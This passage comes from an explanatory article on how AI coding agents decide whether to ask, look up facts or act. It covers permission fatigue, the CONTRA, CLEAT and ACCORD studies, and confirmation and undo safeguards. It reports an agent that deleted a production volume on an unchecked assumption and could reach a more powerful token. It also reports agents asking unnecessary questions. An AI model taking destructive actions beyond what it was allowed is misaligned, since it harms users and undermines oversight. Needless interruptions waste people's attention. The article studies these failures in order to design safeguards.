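Answers about unclear goals increased the amount of text the models processed, by almost 18,000 tokens (words or parts of words) when the goal was missing. But answers about ambiguous context reduced it by about 7,700 tokens, presumably because the agents wasted less effort.

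The larger drawback of permission requests is that they take up people's attention. Ji and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may be harmless, but if people approved 93% of requests without reading them, they would also approve 93% of the dangerous ones. People may also be too few to answer every request, as happened when a blackout sent Waymo's remote assistants more questions than they could handle.

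Agents therefore need to ask more useful questions and fewer unnecessary ones. *CONTRA* (2026) notes that coding agents sometimes ask about things the user has already explained, yet miss questions that matter. It proposes that the agent write a version of the program for each possible answer to a question, run them all, and ask the question only if the programs behave differently. With GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and two other models, this method selected questions better than the other methods tested. The method is harder to apply to deletions, because the agent would need a safe copy of the system in which to try each answer.

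Training can also improve an agent's choice of whether to ask. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and complete instructions, it chose correctly 83.95% of the time. Because this average is below 85.6%, its accuracy on complete instructions must have been below the average, so it asked an unnecessary question on at least 16% of them.

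### Looking up the answer

An agent can answer some questions itself, without asking a person. At PocketOS, the agent might have been able to check which environments used the volume before deleting it. In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined 30 failed runs in a simulated set of everyday apps. In 11 of them, the agent acted on an assumption without looking up the fact it needed. For example, an agent told to delete a payment card from every app removed it from one and never checked the others. In another 10 runs, the agent had already received the fact but overlooked it. A language model classified these failures, so the counts are approximate.

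The ACCORD system pauses the agent before every action that would change something. A second agent reviews what the first has already seen, looks up missing facts without changing anything, and approves or blocks the action. If it blocks the action, it sends the evidence to the first agent, which tries again.

On the harder set of tasks, this raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 42.0% to 62.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 73.4% to 84.2%. Most of GPT-5-mini's gain came from added instructions to explore the apps and inspect their contents instead of guessing, which raised its success rate to 60.4% without the second agent. On the easier set, the instructions raised GPT-5-mini's rate from 63.7% to 72.0%, and the second agent raised it further to 78.0%.

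The source of the check seems to matter. When GPT-5-mini reviewed its own planned actions without looking anything up, its success rate fell slightly, often because wrong assumptions led it to reject good actions. ACCORD's extra checks also use more computing power. The experiment measured completed tasks instead of damage, and VERIHARM-BENCH shows that results on these two measures can differ widely.

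### Confirmation and undo

Crane wanted hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent cannot give on its own, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. People would pay more attention to such requests if they were rare. If an agent runs 200 commands a day and two of them are irreversible, asking about only those two avoids 99% of the interruptions. Ji and colleagues recommend human approval for work on shared controls such as traffic routing. They also suggest that the operating system block certain destructive commands until somebody confirms them, which would work even if the agent failed to recognize that it should ask.

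Railway made the mistake reversible. It now waits 48 hours before carrying out deletions made through the route the agent used, as it already did for deletions in the dashboard, and it also delays deleting backups. In the calculation above, this lowers D, the harm from a wrong guess, so the agent needs less certainty before it acts. The delay resembles the racing game's rule of putting a fallen kart back on the track. A token with narrower permissions would also have limited the damage, as long as the agent could not find a more powerful one in another file.

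Both remedies depend on recognising which actions are dangerous. A rule can easily require confirmation for a command that deletes a volume. But the script that emptied the second file did so by writing to it, which programs do constantly, so a rule that checks for deletions could miss it.

An undo period also helps only if someone notices the damage in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes because a missing database is hard to overlook. A user whose script had merged two files correctly might not open the emptied file for months.
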